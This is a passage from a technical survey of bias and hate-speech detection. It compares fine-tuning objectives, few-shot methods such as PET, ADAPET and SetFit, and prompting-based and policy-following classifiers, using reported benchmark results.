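Using stereotypes as the second task helped most in every case, which supports the researchers' view that the two tasks are related. But sentiment provided about half to three-quarters of that gain, so much of the improvement may come from having any second task. Learning to tell positive film reviews from negative ones may also help a model detect bias in a dataset full of hostile comments.

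Tomar and colleagues also prompted three models with seven or eight billion parameters. On bias in ToxicBias, these models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 with no examples and between 0.50 and 0.55 with five. Every jointly trained model did better, scoring between 0.61 and 0.66. The gap between prompting and training was larger than the gain from the extra task. However, these scores are a poor guide to what prompting can achieve, because the prompted models are small and old, and randomly chosen examples usually worked better than hand-picked ones.

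### Which changes are necessary

None of the five reasons shows that the standard objective is generally inadequate for bias detection. Rare labels are the weakest reason to change it, because a lower threshold has the same effect as a class weight when the probabilities are accurate, and repeating the rare examples reproduces the weighted loss exactly. Focal loss may help a network learn from difficult examples, but the GUS-Net results don't separate this from the effect of the threshold.

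Detecting biased words and predicting individual labellers' answers require more detailed labels. These tasks add terms to the loss or examples to the training set, but every term can be ordinary cross-entropy. Soft labels also change the data but keep the same loss formula. A second task is useful where its labels already exist, but anyone who has to pay for new labels might do better to buy more examples of bias.

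The strongest reason to change the training objective is to stop a classifier from learning shortcuts. If a dialect or an identity word predicts the labels, ordinary training rewards the classifier for using it, and no single threshold will correct this, so the developer has to change either the data or the loss. Where harmless texts about the affected groups are available, adding them is simpler and doesn't require a list of words or a dialect detector. A developer who can't get such texts has a good reason to try a penalty, but should measure false positives for each group afterwards, because both penalties made matters worse in at least one test.

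## Few-shot detection, by training and by prompting

An auditor looking for a new kind of bias, or for bias in a language with no suitable dataset, may have only a few dozen labelled texts. Few-shot training uses these texts to update a model's weights, often with a specially designed objective. Few-shot prompting puts them in the prompt instead, so it needs no training objective.

This difference matters for Aowal and colleagues' claim that learned detectors need a custom objective or a labelled dataset. In the same review of earlier work, they describe PET and ADAPET, two few-shot training methods for classifying text. ADAPET would have been a much better example than the two papers they cited for the claim, because its main innovation is a new objective.

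### Why ordinary training needs more labels

A few labelled examples may not show what the labels mean. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, illustrate this with three restaurant reviews. The first praises a pizza and has label A. The second complains that better sushi is available for half the price and has label B. The third, which is unlabelled, calls a pizza average and overpriced. Its label should be A if the labels separate pizza from sushi, but B if they record whether a review mentions prices. A one-line description of the task would settle which label is correct.

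Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model no such description. Many settings of the output layer's weights will fit ten labeled examples perfectly, and most of them will classify new texts badly.

PET, short for pattern-exploiting training, adds a description of the task to each text. Schick and Schütze compared it with ordinary fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large on several tasks, including predicting a review's star rating and a news story's topic. The figures are accuracy:

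| Labelled examples | Star ratings, ordinary | Star ratings, PET | News topics, ordinary | News topics, PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1% | 52.9% | 25.0% | 87.5% |
| 100 | 53.0% | 61.9% | 86.0% | 88.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.0% | 64.8% | 86.9% | 86.9% |

With ten training examples, the ordinary classifier did about as well as guessing, which would be right 20% of the time for the five star ratings and 25% for the four topics. With 1,000 examples, PET was only slightly better than the ordinary classifier on these two tasks.

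### PET: turning the task into a blank to fill

PET builds on the skill that encoders such as RoBERTa learn in pretraining, which is predicting hidden words. A bias detector could use it as follows:

1. The developer writes a pattern that adds a blank to each text, such as "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women. It was ___."
2. The developer chooses a word for each label, say "sexist" for biased and "fair" for unbiased. Schick and Schütze call this mapping a verbalizer.
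3. The program compares the probabilities the model gives to the two words and fine-tunes the model with cross-entropy on the few labelled texts.
4. It repeats this with other patterns, producing one model per pattern.
5. The models jointly give soft labels to a large collection of unlabelled texts, with their combined probabilities taking the place of people's votes.
6. An ordinary classifier trains on the soft labels and becomes the detector.

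Suppose the model gives "sexist" a probability of 0.03, "fair" 0.01, and the rest of its vocabulary the remaining 0.96. PET normalizes over only the two label words, so the probability of bias is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 0.75. If the text is biased, the loss is −ln 0.75, or 0.29. The word "sexist" already has a meaning for the model before fine-tuning begins, so a few examples can be enough.

The original version of PET also has an extra term in its loss:

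L = (1 − α) × cross-entropy on the labels + α × loss on predicting hidden words

The extra term continues training the model on its original task, so that it doesn't lose its general language ability while adapting to ten examples. Schick and Schütze set α to 0.0001 because the loss on hidden words is typically much larger than the loss on labels. The term helped a great deal with ten examples, but with more examples it mattered less and sometimes lowered accuracy.

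Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, dropped PET's extra term and fine-tuned each model with plain cross-entropy. PET still came close to the accuracy of non-expert people on 7 of 11 practical classification tasks, each with 50 labelled examples. So most of PET's benefit seems to come from rewriting the task and using unlabelled texts. An auditor can generate as many unlabelled texts as necessary with the audited model.

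The wording of the pattern affects accuracy, but someone with only ten labeled examples has none to spare for comparing patterns. On star ratings, accuracy with ten examples ranged from 39.6% to 52.4% depending on the pattern, while the combined detector reached 52.9%. In later experiments, Schick and Schütze wrote 23 patterns per task and found that any four of them did nearly as well as all 23. Adding patterns made of random words barely lowered accuracy as long as a few good ones remained.

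Training on so few texts can also fail outright. Schick and Schütze restarted a run with a new random seed if the model got fewer than half of its own training examples right, or if it gave every text the same label. Both checks work without a labelled test set.

### ADAPET: a changed objective

*Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training* (Tam, Menon and colleagues, 2021) introduces ADAPET, a method designed to work without the unlabelled texts that PET uses, about 9,000 per task in the paper's comparison. ADAPET changes the training objective in two ways to extract more information from each labelled text.

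The first change concerns words that aren't labels. In the example above, PET's loss is only 0.29 even though the model thinks "sexist" is a poor way to fill the blank, because PET ignores the other 0.96 of the probability. ADAPET uses the probabilities over the whole vocabulary:

L = −ln p(correct word) − Σ ln(1 − p(wrong word))

The sum covers the words for the wrong labels. Here the loss is −ln 0.03 − ln 0.99, or 3.52. The first term falls only if the model makes "sexist" more probable relative to all other words, and the second penalises "fair" separately.

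The other change, called label conditioning, trains the model to predict words in the text from the label, instead of the reverse. The program fills in the label and hides random words of the text. With "It was sexist" at the end, the model should predict the missing word in "hire more ___". If the program fills in the wrong label, "fair", it trains the model not to predict the original word.

Tam and colleagues tested each change with the same 32 labelled examples per task. When the task was to decide whether one text implies another, accuracy was 57.0% with PET's objective, 64.3% with the vocabulary-wide loss and 75.1% when label conditioning was added. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the gains were much smaller, from 77.5% to 78.1% and then 79.4%. This is good evidence that a custom objective can help when labels are scarce. But Tam and colleagues also used a full labelled development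 set to decide when to stop training and how many words to hide, so the method relied on more than 32 labels.

None of these tasks involved bias, and label conditioning could cause problems in bias detection. Training a model to predict "women" from the label "sexist" strengthens the link between the two. Other researchers add penalties to remove this identity-word shortcut. Tam and colleagues hid words at random and suggest choosing them more carefully. Training a bias detector might require leaving the names of groups visible.

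### SetFit: learning from pairs

Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, avoid patterns and label words altogether. Their method, SetFit, starts with a sentence transformer, a model pretrained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. It then learns from pairs of labelled texts. For a pair with vectors u and v, the loss is:

L = (cos(u, v) − t)²

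Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, and t is 1 if the texts have the same label and 0 otherwise. Training moves the vectors of biased texts closer together and away from those of unbiased texts. A simple classifier then learns to separate the two groups, using an ordinary loss.

Pairing the texts in a small dataset gives the encoder many more comparisons to learn from, because K texts form K(K − 1)/2 different pairs. For example, 32 texts form 496 pairs, though the pairs contain no labels beyond the original 32. SetFit doesn't usually need all the pairs, and Tunstall and colleagues sampled 80 by default for a task with two labels.

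On tasks such as classifying reviews, emotions and spam, SetFit averaged 62.3 out of 100 with eight examples per label, compared with 58.3 for ADAPET and 43.0 for ordinary fine-tuning of a model three times as large. With 64 examples per label, the three scores rose to 75.3, 73.8 and 69.7. Ordinary fine-tuning on the full datasets scored 84.8, so a better training objective only partly made up for having fewer labelled examples.

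### Few-shot training on hateful text

Researchers have used these methods on abusive language, which is close to social bias but includes attacks on individuals. *How to Solve Few-Shot Abusive Content Detection* (2023) adds "It was ___" to a post to identify the kind of abuse and "It was targeted at ___" to identify the victim. In one mapping, "threatening" stands for the label "threat" and "neutral" for "normal". A dataset with different categories needs only a new list of words.

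The patterns also work in other languages if the model has learned the language well enough to fill the blank. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses short templates such as "Ye hai ___!" ("This is ___!") to detect hate speech in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters. It also tests a mixed prompt that replaces some of the words with trainable vectors.

In *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2023) used SetFit to study which examples to train on. People in Germany and India listed slurs, the names of targeted groups and neutral words that often appear in hateful posts. The researchers then trained detectors on 64 or 96 of 128 labelled tweets in each language, chosen either at random or by first including every tweet with a listed slur or group name. In German, a random set of 64 contained 3 slurs and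 4 group names, compared with 12 and 10 in a set chosen with the list.

They tested the detectors on HateCheck, a collection of test posts covering many kinds of hate speech. The figures are F1:

| Training tweets | German | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| 64 at random | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 64 chosen with the list | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 96 at random | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 96 chosen with the list | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| All 128 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

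The chosen tweets did better each time, and 96 of them beat the full set of 128. But many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, and all the scores are low. The selection method may also depend on having harmless tweets that mention the listed groups, so that the model doesn't rely on the group names alone.

Maronikolakis and colleagues trained with SetFit throughout, so their results don't show whether its objective beats ordinary fine-tuning on hate speech. The evidence for custom objectives comes mainly from other kinds of text. It supports a limited version of the claim about learned detectors: plain fine-tuning often fails with a few dozen labels, and a custom objective is one of several remedies. Rewriting the task, as PET does, can be another.

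### Few-shot prompting with 32 examples

Few-shot prompting became practical once models were large enough to continue a pattern in the prompt. *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (2021) describes an early version with three examples. In one set-up, GPT-3 received two sexist comments and one harmless comment, each followed by its label, and was asked to label a fourth. In another, the examples were one sexist comment, one racist comment and one that was neither.

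Prabhumoye and colleagues tested the approach more thoroughly with three models from Nvidia's Megatron family, which had 1.3, 8.3 and 530 billion parameters (weights). For each new post, their program searched SBIC's training set for the most similar posts, 16 with the answer "Yes" and 16 with the answer "No". The similarity measure, TF-IDF, counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Every example in the prompt came with the same question, for instance "Does this post contain intentional insults?" The same model can detect lewdness instead of insults if the examples and the question are changed, while a trained classifier would need new training or another output.

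The table compares F1 on SBIC with that of Sap and colleagues' fine-tuned model. The second column gives the F1 of a rule that flags every post.

| Task | Flag every post | 1.3 billion | 8.3 billion | 530 billion | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 0.733 | 0.735 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Intentional insult | 0.694 | 0.690 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.786 |
| Aimed at a group | 0.583 | 0.606 | 0.653 | 0.737 | 0.699 |
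| Lewd | 0.175 | 0.221 | 0.280 | 0.411 | 0.807 |

The largest prompted model beat the fine-tuned model on three of the four tasks, and the smaller prompted models lost to the fine-tuned model on all four. A huge model given 32 examples could therefore match a small one trained on tens of thousands of labels. But the fine-tuned model was GPT-2, which is more than 300 times smaller than the largest prompted model, so the comparison doesn't show whether prompting or fine-tuning works better on the same model.

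Lewd posts were the exception. The largest model's AUC was 0.785 on lewd posts and 0.786 on offensive ones, so it distinguished each kind from other posts about equally well. Its F1 was much lower on lewd posts because they are rare. Giving the model equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" examples may have lowered F1 further by suggesting that half of all posts are lewd.

Prompting did worse on HASOC, a dataset of English social media posts from a 2019 competition. At finding hateful, offensive or profane posts, the largest model had a macro-F1 of 0.658, while the best fine-tuned entry in the competition had scored 0.788. Another task was to decide whether insults had a target, and 85% did. The largest model's macro-F1 was 0.363, lower than the 0.460 it would have got by always answering "Yes". A smaller model, with 8.3 billion parameters, reached 0.513, slightly above the fine-tuned entry's 0.511.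 The balanced examples may again have misrepresented how common each answer was.

These models are all very old now, but the experiments are still useful because Prabhumoye and colleagues changed one part of the prompt at a time, which shows what the examples contribute.

### What the examples contribute

Similar examples worked better than random ones, but the advantage shrank as models grew. Compared with 16 random examples of each answer, similar examples raised AUC by an average of 9.6% for the smallest model and 3.4% for the largest. In tests with 8 to 96 examples, adding more improved detection of posts aimed at a group until the number reached between 32 and 48.

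Cutting the pool of labelled posts from about 35,000 to 100 lowered the largest model's average AUC only from 0.776 to 0.762. The 32 examples chosen for their similarity to a new post then make up a third of the pool, so they can't all be very similar to it. Choosing examples at random from the same pool gave an AUC of 0.756. An auditor using a large model could therefore label 100 texts in a day or so and choose examples from them at random, with little loss in AUC.

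The example posts mattered far more than the question. For intentional insults, leaving out the question lowered the largest model's AUC from 0.766 to 0.748. Leaving out the example posts while keeping their answers lowered it to 0.527, close to chance.

A simple baseline detected intentional insults better than the largest model did with the same examples, with an F1 of 0.824 against 0.800. The baseline used Sentence-BERT, a sentence transformer, to measure how similar each new post was to its nearest "Yes" posts and its nearest "No" posts, then chose the answer with the higher average similarity. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that certain names and nouns, such as "clinton", appear in SBIC mostly in posts with one label. This is a weakness in the test, because a method can often get the answer right by finding posts on the same subject.

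They then chose examples so that the "Yes" and "No" posts were equally similar to the new post. The baseline's AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.235, but the largest model's fell only from 0.776 to 0.742, so the model was evidently doing more than matching subjects. Even so, a high score on SBIC is weak evidence that a detector will recognise insults about subjects missing from its examples.

### Giving the model wrong labels

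Prabhumoye and colleagues also put wrong answers in the prompt, again for intentional insults. These are the largest model's AUCs:

| Answers in the prompt | Similar examples | Random balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.766 | 0.756 |
| Half wrong | 0.611 | 0.638 |
| All wrong | 0.381 | 0.447 |

With every label flipped, the models had an AUC of 0.381, which is worse than the 0.5 that guessing would give. The paper describes the models as robust to wrong labels and takes this score to mean that they still identified intentional insults more than a third of the time, but AUC doesn't measure the share of insults that a model identifies.

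The AUC would have stayed at 0.766 if the flipped labels had had no effect, and fallen to 0.234 (1 − 0.766) if the model had followed them completely and ranked the posts in reverse order. The actual figure is nearly three-quarters of the way from 0.766 to 0.234, so the model mostly followed the wrong labels. Flipping the labels had less effect when the examples were random, perhaps because a similar post is a closer guide to how the new one should be labelled.

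The result with half the labels wrong is better evidence of robustness, because the AUC stayed above 0.6 even though those labels carry no information about which posts are insults. That performance must have come from the question and the model's pretraining. Correct labels added another 12 to 16 percentage points.

The examples therefore convey this dataset's convention for labelling borderline posts, as well as the general idea of an insult. A model can't infer from the word "intentional" that "probably" counts as yes in SBIC, but it can learn some of the convention from 32 labelled posts, and it will also learn any mistakes in their labels.

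Labels can also be flipped by accident. Spliethöver, Knebler and colleagues (*Adaptive Prompting*, 2025) found that the values recording biased implications in their copy of SBIC seemed to be reversed, with 1 meaning no bias, so they switched them back. Anyone who copied examples without noticing would have given a model reversed labels, and testing the detector against the same column would not have revealed the mistake.

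### Example choice in newer models

Spliethöver and colleagues tested newer models that had learned to follow instructions: Mistral (7 billion parameters), Command-R (35 billion) and Llama 3 (70 billion). Every prompt described the task, and some added a definition of bias or a few examples. The table gives macro-F1 on StereoSet for the two larger models, with four examples where there are any:

| Added to the task description | Command-R | Llama 3 |
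|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.462 | 0.575 |
| A definition | 0.527 | 0.637 |
| Random examples | 0.674 | 0.725 |
| One example per type of bias | 0.675 | 0.739 |
| Similar examples | 0.701 | 0.798 |

Four random examples helped more than a definition, which fits the idea that examples teach a labelling convention. StereoSet's convention in this experiment was unusual because only the stereotype in each item counted as biased, while its opposite and the unrelated option counted as unbiased. By that rule, "Girls tend to be more determined than boys" is unbiased, although many definitions of bias would cover any such generalisation. Examples can show a model this rule even if nobody has written it down.

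Similar examples may have performed best on StereoSet partly because of how the data were split. Each item supplied three texts with the same opening sentence, and Spliethöver and colleagues divided the texts at random between training and testing. A search for similar examples would therefore often find other texts from the same item as the test text. If it finds both and they are labelled "unbiased", the test text must be the stereotype.

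On SBIC, random examples worked slightly better than similar ones. Depending on the model, the best prompts scored between 0.788 and 0.831 with random examples and between 0.770 and 0.825 with similar ones. Prabhumoye and colleagues found otherwise on the same dataset, perhaps because Spliethöver and colleagues didn't require equal numbers of examples from each class. The seven posts most similar to a racist joke may all be racist jokes, so the prompt would contain no contrasting examples. Majumdar and colleagues, who tested a mixture of datasets, found that similar examples worked better than random ones and that five were enough for a significant gain.

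Examples don't always help. Mistral scored 0.711 on StereoSet with the task description alone, but 0.665 with random examples and 0.681 with one per type of bias. Across all the combinations of definitions, examples and other additions, Llama 3's macro-F1 ranged from 0.483, about as good as guessing, to 0.817, so even a capable model can perform poorly with an untested prompt.

Spliethöver and colleagues' solution was to train an encoder to choose the best of 64 combinations for each text, which raised Llama 3's score on StereoSet to 0.853. But training the encoder took 64 verdicts on each of thousands of labelled texts, and that many labels could be used to train an ordinary detector. The encoder also worked less well on datasets it hadn't trained on.

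### How many examples, and in what order

Adding examples can make a detector worse. Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, asked models whether passages from search results were biased towards men, biased towards women or neutral. They tried prompts with no examples, with one neutral example, and with one example of each kind. These are the accuracies on 893 passages that crowd workers had labelled:

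| Model | No examples | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.798 | 0.756 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.748 | 0.815 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.756 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.498 | 0.735 | 0.717 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.092 | 0.375 | 0.732 |

The four models trained to follow instructions did better with one example than with three, both here and on a second dataset. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such training, often gave no answer without examples. With three examples, its accuracy was 0.732, but 71% of the passages were neutral, so labeling every passage neutral would have scored nearly as well. Its agreement with people beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.19.

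The third example may have done harm by teaching the models the wrong convention. It is a passage about how hard motherhood can be, which objects to the popular image of the always happy mother. It is labeled "Female", although Majumdar and colleagues' policy treats challenging a stereotype as safe. A model that learned from this example might start to flag any passage that focuses on women. Agreement with people fell from a kappa of 0.57 with one example to 0.28 with three for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 0.43 to 0.23 for GPT-4o.

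The mixture of labels is another possible cause. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) cites earlier findings that models favour the label most common in the prompt and the label of the last example. In the prompt with three examples, two had a gendered label and the last was labelled "Female", while fewer than a third of the passages did have a gendered label. Mousavian and colleagues didn't vary the order or the mixture, so their results can't separate these explanations.

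*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* shows that models can also learn accidental features of the examples, such as a link between a text's length and its label. If the biased examples in a prompt are all one-line jokes and the unbiased ones are paragraphs, a detector may miss a stereotype in a chatbot's long answer. The trained classifiers that relied on group names made the same kind of mistake, but a prompt is much easier to correct because an auditor can replace a few examples in minutes.

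Neither Prabhumoye and colleagues nor Spliethöver and colleagues tested whether the order of examples affects the verdicts. An auditor can check this without new labels by running the detector on the same few hundred outputs several times, shuffling or replacing the examples each time, and counting how many verdicts change. If the share of flagged outputs varies by five percentage points between prompts, a three-point difference between two chatbots means little unless the same prompt was used for both, and even then the difference may depend on which examples the prompt contained.

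## Zero-shot detection from a description

Unlike few-shot prompting, zero-shot prompting requires no labelled texts, so an auditor can start as soon as they have written a description of bias. Early experiments used language models that could do little more than continue a text. Newer models can work from a long written policy, and some developers now train models specifically to do this.

### Self-diagnosis

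Schick and colleagues called their 2021 method self-diagnosis because they wanted to know whether a model could recognise undesirable features in its own output. Their program puts a text in quotation marks and adds the question "Does the above text contain ___?", with a description of the feature in the gap. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the program looks up how probable the model considers "Yes" and "No" as the next word. It ignores all other words:

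p(feature) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Suppose the text is "I'm going to hunt you down!" and the description is "a threat". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.24 and "No" 0.06, with the remaining 0.70 spread over other words, the probability of a threat is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.06), or 0.80. PET compares its label words in the same way, but self-diagnosis doesn't fine-tune the model.

The experiment covered six features that Perspective API scores, including toxicity, threats and identity attacks. Average accuracy was 72.7% for GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and 87.3% for the largest T5 (11 billion). The smallest GPT-2 (117 million) did no better than chance on any of the six features.

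The test was easier than a real audit. For each feature, Schick and colleagues tested only the 10,000 sentences with the highest Perspective scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, which left out the doubtful cases in between. Most of the descriptions also came almost word for word from Perspective's own definitions. Perspective supplied the labels, so the figures measure agreement with another classifier. In a separate check on GPT2-XL's continuations of 100 prompts, Perspective detected each feature in 43.8% of the continuations on average, while crowd workers did so in 25.2%.

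The method still used 2,000 labelled examples to set its threshold. An auditor with no labelled texts would have to guess the threshold.

### Two poor results

In *Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language*, Bauer, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) tried a similar prompt on 1,209 Reddit comments with human labels. They asked GPT-Neo, an open model, whether each comment contained bias, and used a fixed threshold of 0.5. Accuracy was 42.1%, lower than the 51% they would have got by always answering "No". When they left out the question, accuracy rose to 50.3%.

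In *Can Instruction Fine-Tuned Language Models Identify Social Bias through Prompting?*, Dige, Tian and colleagues (2023) did slightly better with Alpaca 7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They turned items from BBQ, a set of questions for measuring bias, into short exchanges between a person and an assistant. In one, the person asks which of two people at a courthouse was a criminal, and the assistant picks the one with tattoos. Half of the exchanges were labeled "biased", and the best of eight prompts reached 56.7% accuracy.

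| Model | Parameters | Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | Machine-written sentences with extreme scores | 72.7% |
| Largest T5 | 11 billion | The same sentences | 87.3% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | Reddit comments | 42.1% |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | Questions and answers | 56.7% |

Size may explain T5's lead over GPT2-XL, but not the 30-point gap between GPT2-XL and GPT-Neo, which are about the same size. Bauer and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from the texts. The comments they used were written by real people, while the other texts were a model's most extreme sentences, as picked out by an abuse detector. The threshold also mattered, since tuning it would have raised GPT-Neo's accuracy to at least 51%, the accuracy it would get by flagging nothing.

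The wording also differed. Schick and colleagues described a particular feature, while Bauer and colleagues asked about "bias" in general. Word choice had a large effect in another of their experiments, in which GPT-Neo had to name the kind of bias in a comment. Among the prompts that were incomplete sentences for the model to finish, all those that scored above 80% on comments about political affiliation contained the word "bias", and all those that scored below 10% contained "toxicity".

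The labels probably explain part of Alpaca's low score. If the context didn't settle the question, any definite answer counted as biased. Dige and colleagues picked these answers at random, so "the one without tattoos" would also count, although it repeats no stereotype. Alpaca did best when the prompt listed nine kinds of bias and asked for reasons. When asked to think step by step, it did no better than guessing. The original LLaMA models, which weren't trained to follow instructions, labeled nearly everything biased.

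### Applying a written policy

As models got better at following instructions, prompts grew from single questions to whole policies. A policy can define bias, list the groups it covers and make exceptions. The model can also reason in writing before it gives a verdict. But a model that recognises stereotypes may still fail to apply the policy's rules about them.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He et al., 2026) tested how well models apply unfamiliar rules. Each of its 1,000 conversations came with three policies of increasing difficulty, each containing about 20 rules. The model had to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke. In the easiest policies, each rule applies independently. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can cancel or tighten another. The hardest policies express the rules in invented terms, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about safety.

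The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the next and 12.9% at the hardest. One mistake makes the whole answer wrong, so accuracy on individual rules can be much higher than these figures. A model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time would get all 20 right in about 54% of cases, if its errors were independent.

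The drop at the second level suggests that models may struggle with bias detection, where policies depend heavily on exceptions, such as those for rebuttals of stereotypes and reclaimed slurs. Zhang and colleagues studied ten areas of safety, not bias in particular, so their results don't show how often models get these exceptions wrong.

### Detectors trained to follow any policy

A developer can train a model to apply policies without knowing in advance which one an auditor will use. OpenAI released two open models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as reasoning models that interpret a user's policy at the time of use. Users supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

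An auditor can use these detectors zero-shot, by writing a new policy and applying it immediately with no labelled examples, but the detectors' skill at applying it comes partly from specialised training. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives some idea of how much this training helps. In one test, the prompt contained several policies and an answer counted only if it was right for all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model from which OpenAI made it. For the smaller model, the figures were 43.6% and 32.1%. The general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

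The training helped less on ToxicChat, a public collection of messages to a chatbot. There the larger detector had an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.77 for its general version and 0.81 for gpt-5-thinking.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Because reasoning is slow and expensive, OpenAI's own moderation system uses small, fast classifiers to select content for its reasoning model to examine. gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may help an auditor spot mistakes, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

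### Choosing a definition instead of labels

In zero-shot prompting, the definition in the prompt sets what counts as bias, instead of labelled examples. Labellers can judge a sentence like "women are natural carers" when they come to it, but the author of a prompt has to write a general rule that covers it in advance. Where the rule is vague or doesn't cover a case, the model relies on what it learned about bias in earlier training, which the auditor usually can't inspect.

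*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) examines how much these choices vary. It breaks down 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, social media policies, official documents and chatbots into 14 elements. Almost all the definitions name a target and describe what is objectionable. Only some mention implicit hate, list protected characteristics, or exempt attacks on a person's ideas or personality.

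They then combined the elements into new definitions and put these into zero-shot prompts for three models with at most eight billion parameters. The choice of definition affected the results differently depending on the model and dataset. Extra detail sometimes reduced the number of hateful texts a model missed, and sometimes mainly reduced false alarms. It was most useful for cases that needed fine distinctions, such as implicit hate. A longer definition isn't always better, so an auditor has to test a definition with the model that will apply it.

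A detector can apply its prompt correctly and still score badly if the test labels follow a different definition. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) used two language models to check the labels in public safety benchmarks against a written policy. They removed the 16% of user requests whose labels conflicted with the policy according to both models. Most of these requests had been labeled harmful. On WildGuardTest, one of the benchmarks, removing them raised the F1 of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b from 0.71 to 0.85 with the same detector and prompt. That detector wasn't one of the two models that checked the labels. Part of the gain may come from removing hard cases, which both models could have misjudged.

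The texts used to check a zero-shot detector's error rates should therefore be labeled according to the definition in its prompt. A published audit should include the definition too, because "8% of outputs were biased" means little without it.

### Wording and the preference for one answer

Two prompts with the same meaning can give quite different results. When Schick and colleagues removed the words "Question:" and "Answer:" from their template, accuracy fell sharply for almost all models, but replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" made little difference. When they asked about "toxic language" without explaining the term, the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones still did reasonably well.

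One reason for this sensitivity is that a model may favour one answer whatever the text, because "Yes" is a more likely word than "No" after a certain question, for example. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) corrects for this by giving each answer a weight. With two answers, the correction needs only one number, α, which changes the probability of "Yes" just as a class weight in training does. This has the same effect on verdicts as moving the threshold from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + α), so an α below 1 counteracts a preference for "Yes".

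An auditor can choose α without labels in two ways. In prior matching, the auditor runs the prompt on many unlabelled texts and adjusts α until the average probability of "Yes" equals the expected share of positive texts, which is 50% unless there is reason to assume otherwise. A quicker way is to run the prompt once with an empty text and set α to the probability of "No" divided by that of "Yes".

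Suppose that with an empty text, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20. Then α is 1/3, and the threshold moves to 0.75. A text with an original probability of 0.67 now falls below the threshold, so the verdict changes from biased to unbiased.

Liusie and colleagues tried many combinations of prompts and answer words with Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. These are the average accuracies on three of their datasets:

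| Task | No correction | Empty text | Prior matching | Best weights, chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 85.4% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 65.4% | 77.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another, or neither? | 45.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% | 79.4% |

Prior matching did nearly as well as weights chosen with labels. It also made the wording matter less. For film reviews, the standard deviation between set-ups fell from 12.7 to 3.3 percentage points.

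Prior matching requires an auditor to assume what share of the texts is biased, which is what the audit is supposed to measure. If 4% of a chatbot's outputs are biased and the auditor assumes 50%, the correction will raise the probabilities until they average 50%, and the detector will flag many harmless outputs. The empty-text method doesn't depend on the collection of texts, so it seems safer, but neither method was tested on bias.

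### Over-flagging

Models from 2026 are much more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged most of the unbiased texts in Majumdar and colleagues' test, but they can still produce too many false alarms for an audit. Ovalle and colleagues gave several of them a policy with 14 categories of harm, one of which is hate and harassment, and tested them on 4,338 chatbot responses. They compared these models with Iris Content Guard, a classifier they had trained on the same policy:

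| Detector | How it works | F1 | Safe responses flagged | Harmful responses caught at the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Trained on labels | 0.89 | 5.8% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | General model with the policy | 0.81 | 11.0% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General model with the policy | 0.80 | 12.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | General model with the policy | 0.79 | 12.2% | 39.5% |
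| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | Trained to follow policies | 0.71 | 4.5% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Trained to follow policies | 0.65 | 8.6% | 31.0% |

The last column shows how many harmful responses each detector caught when its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of the safe ones.

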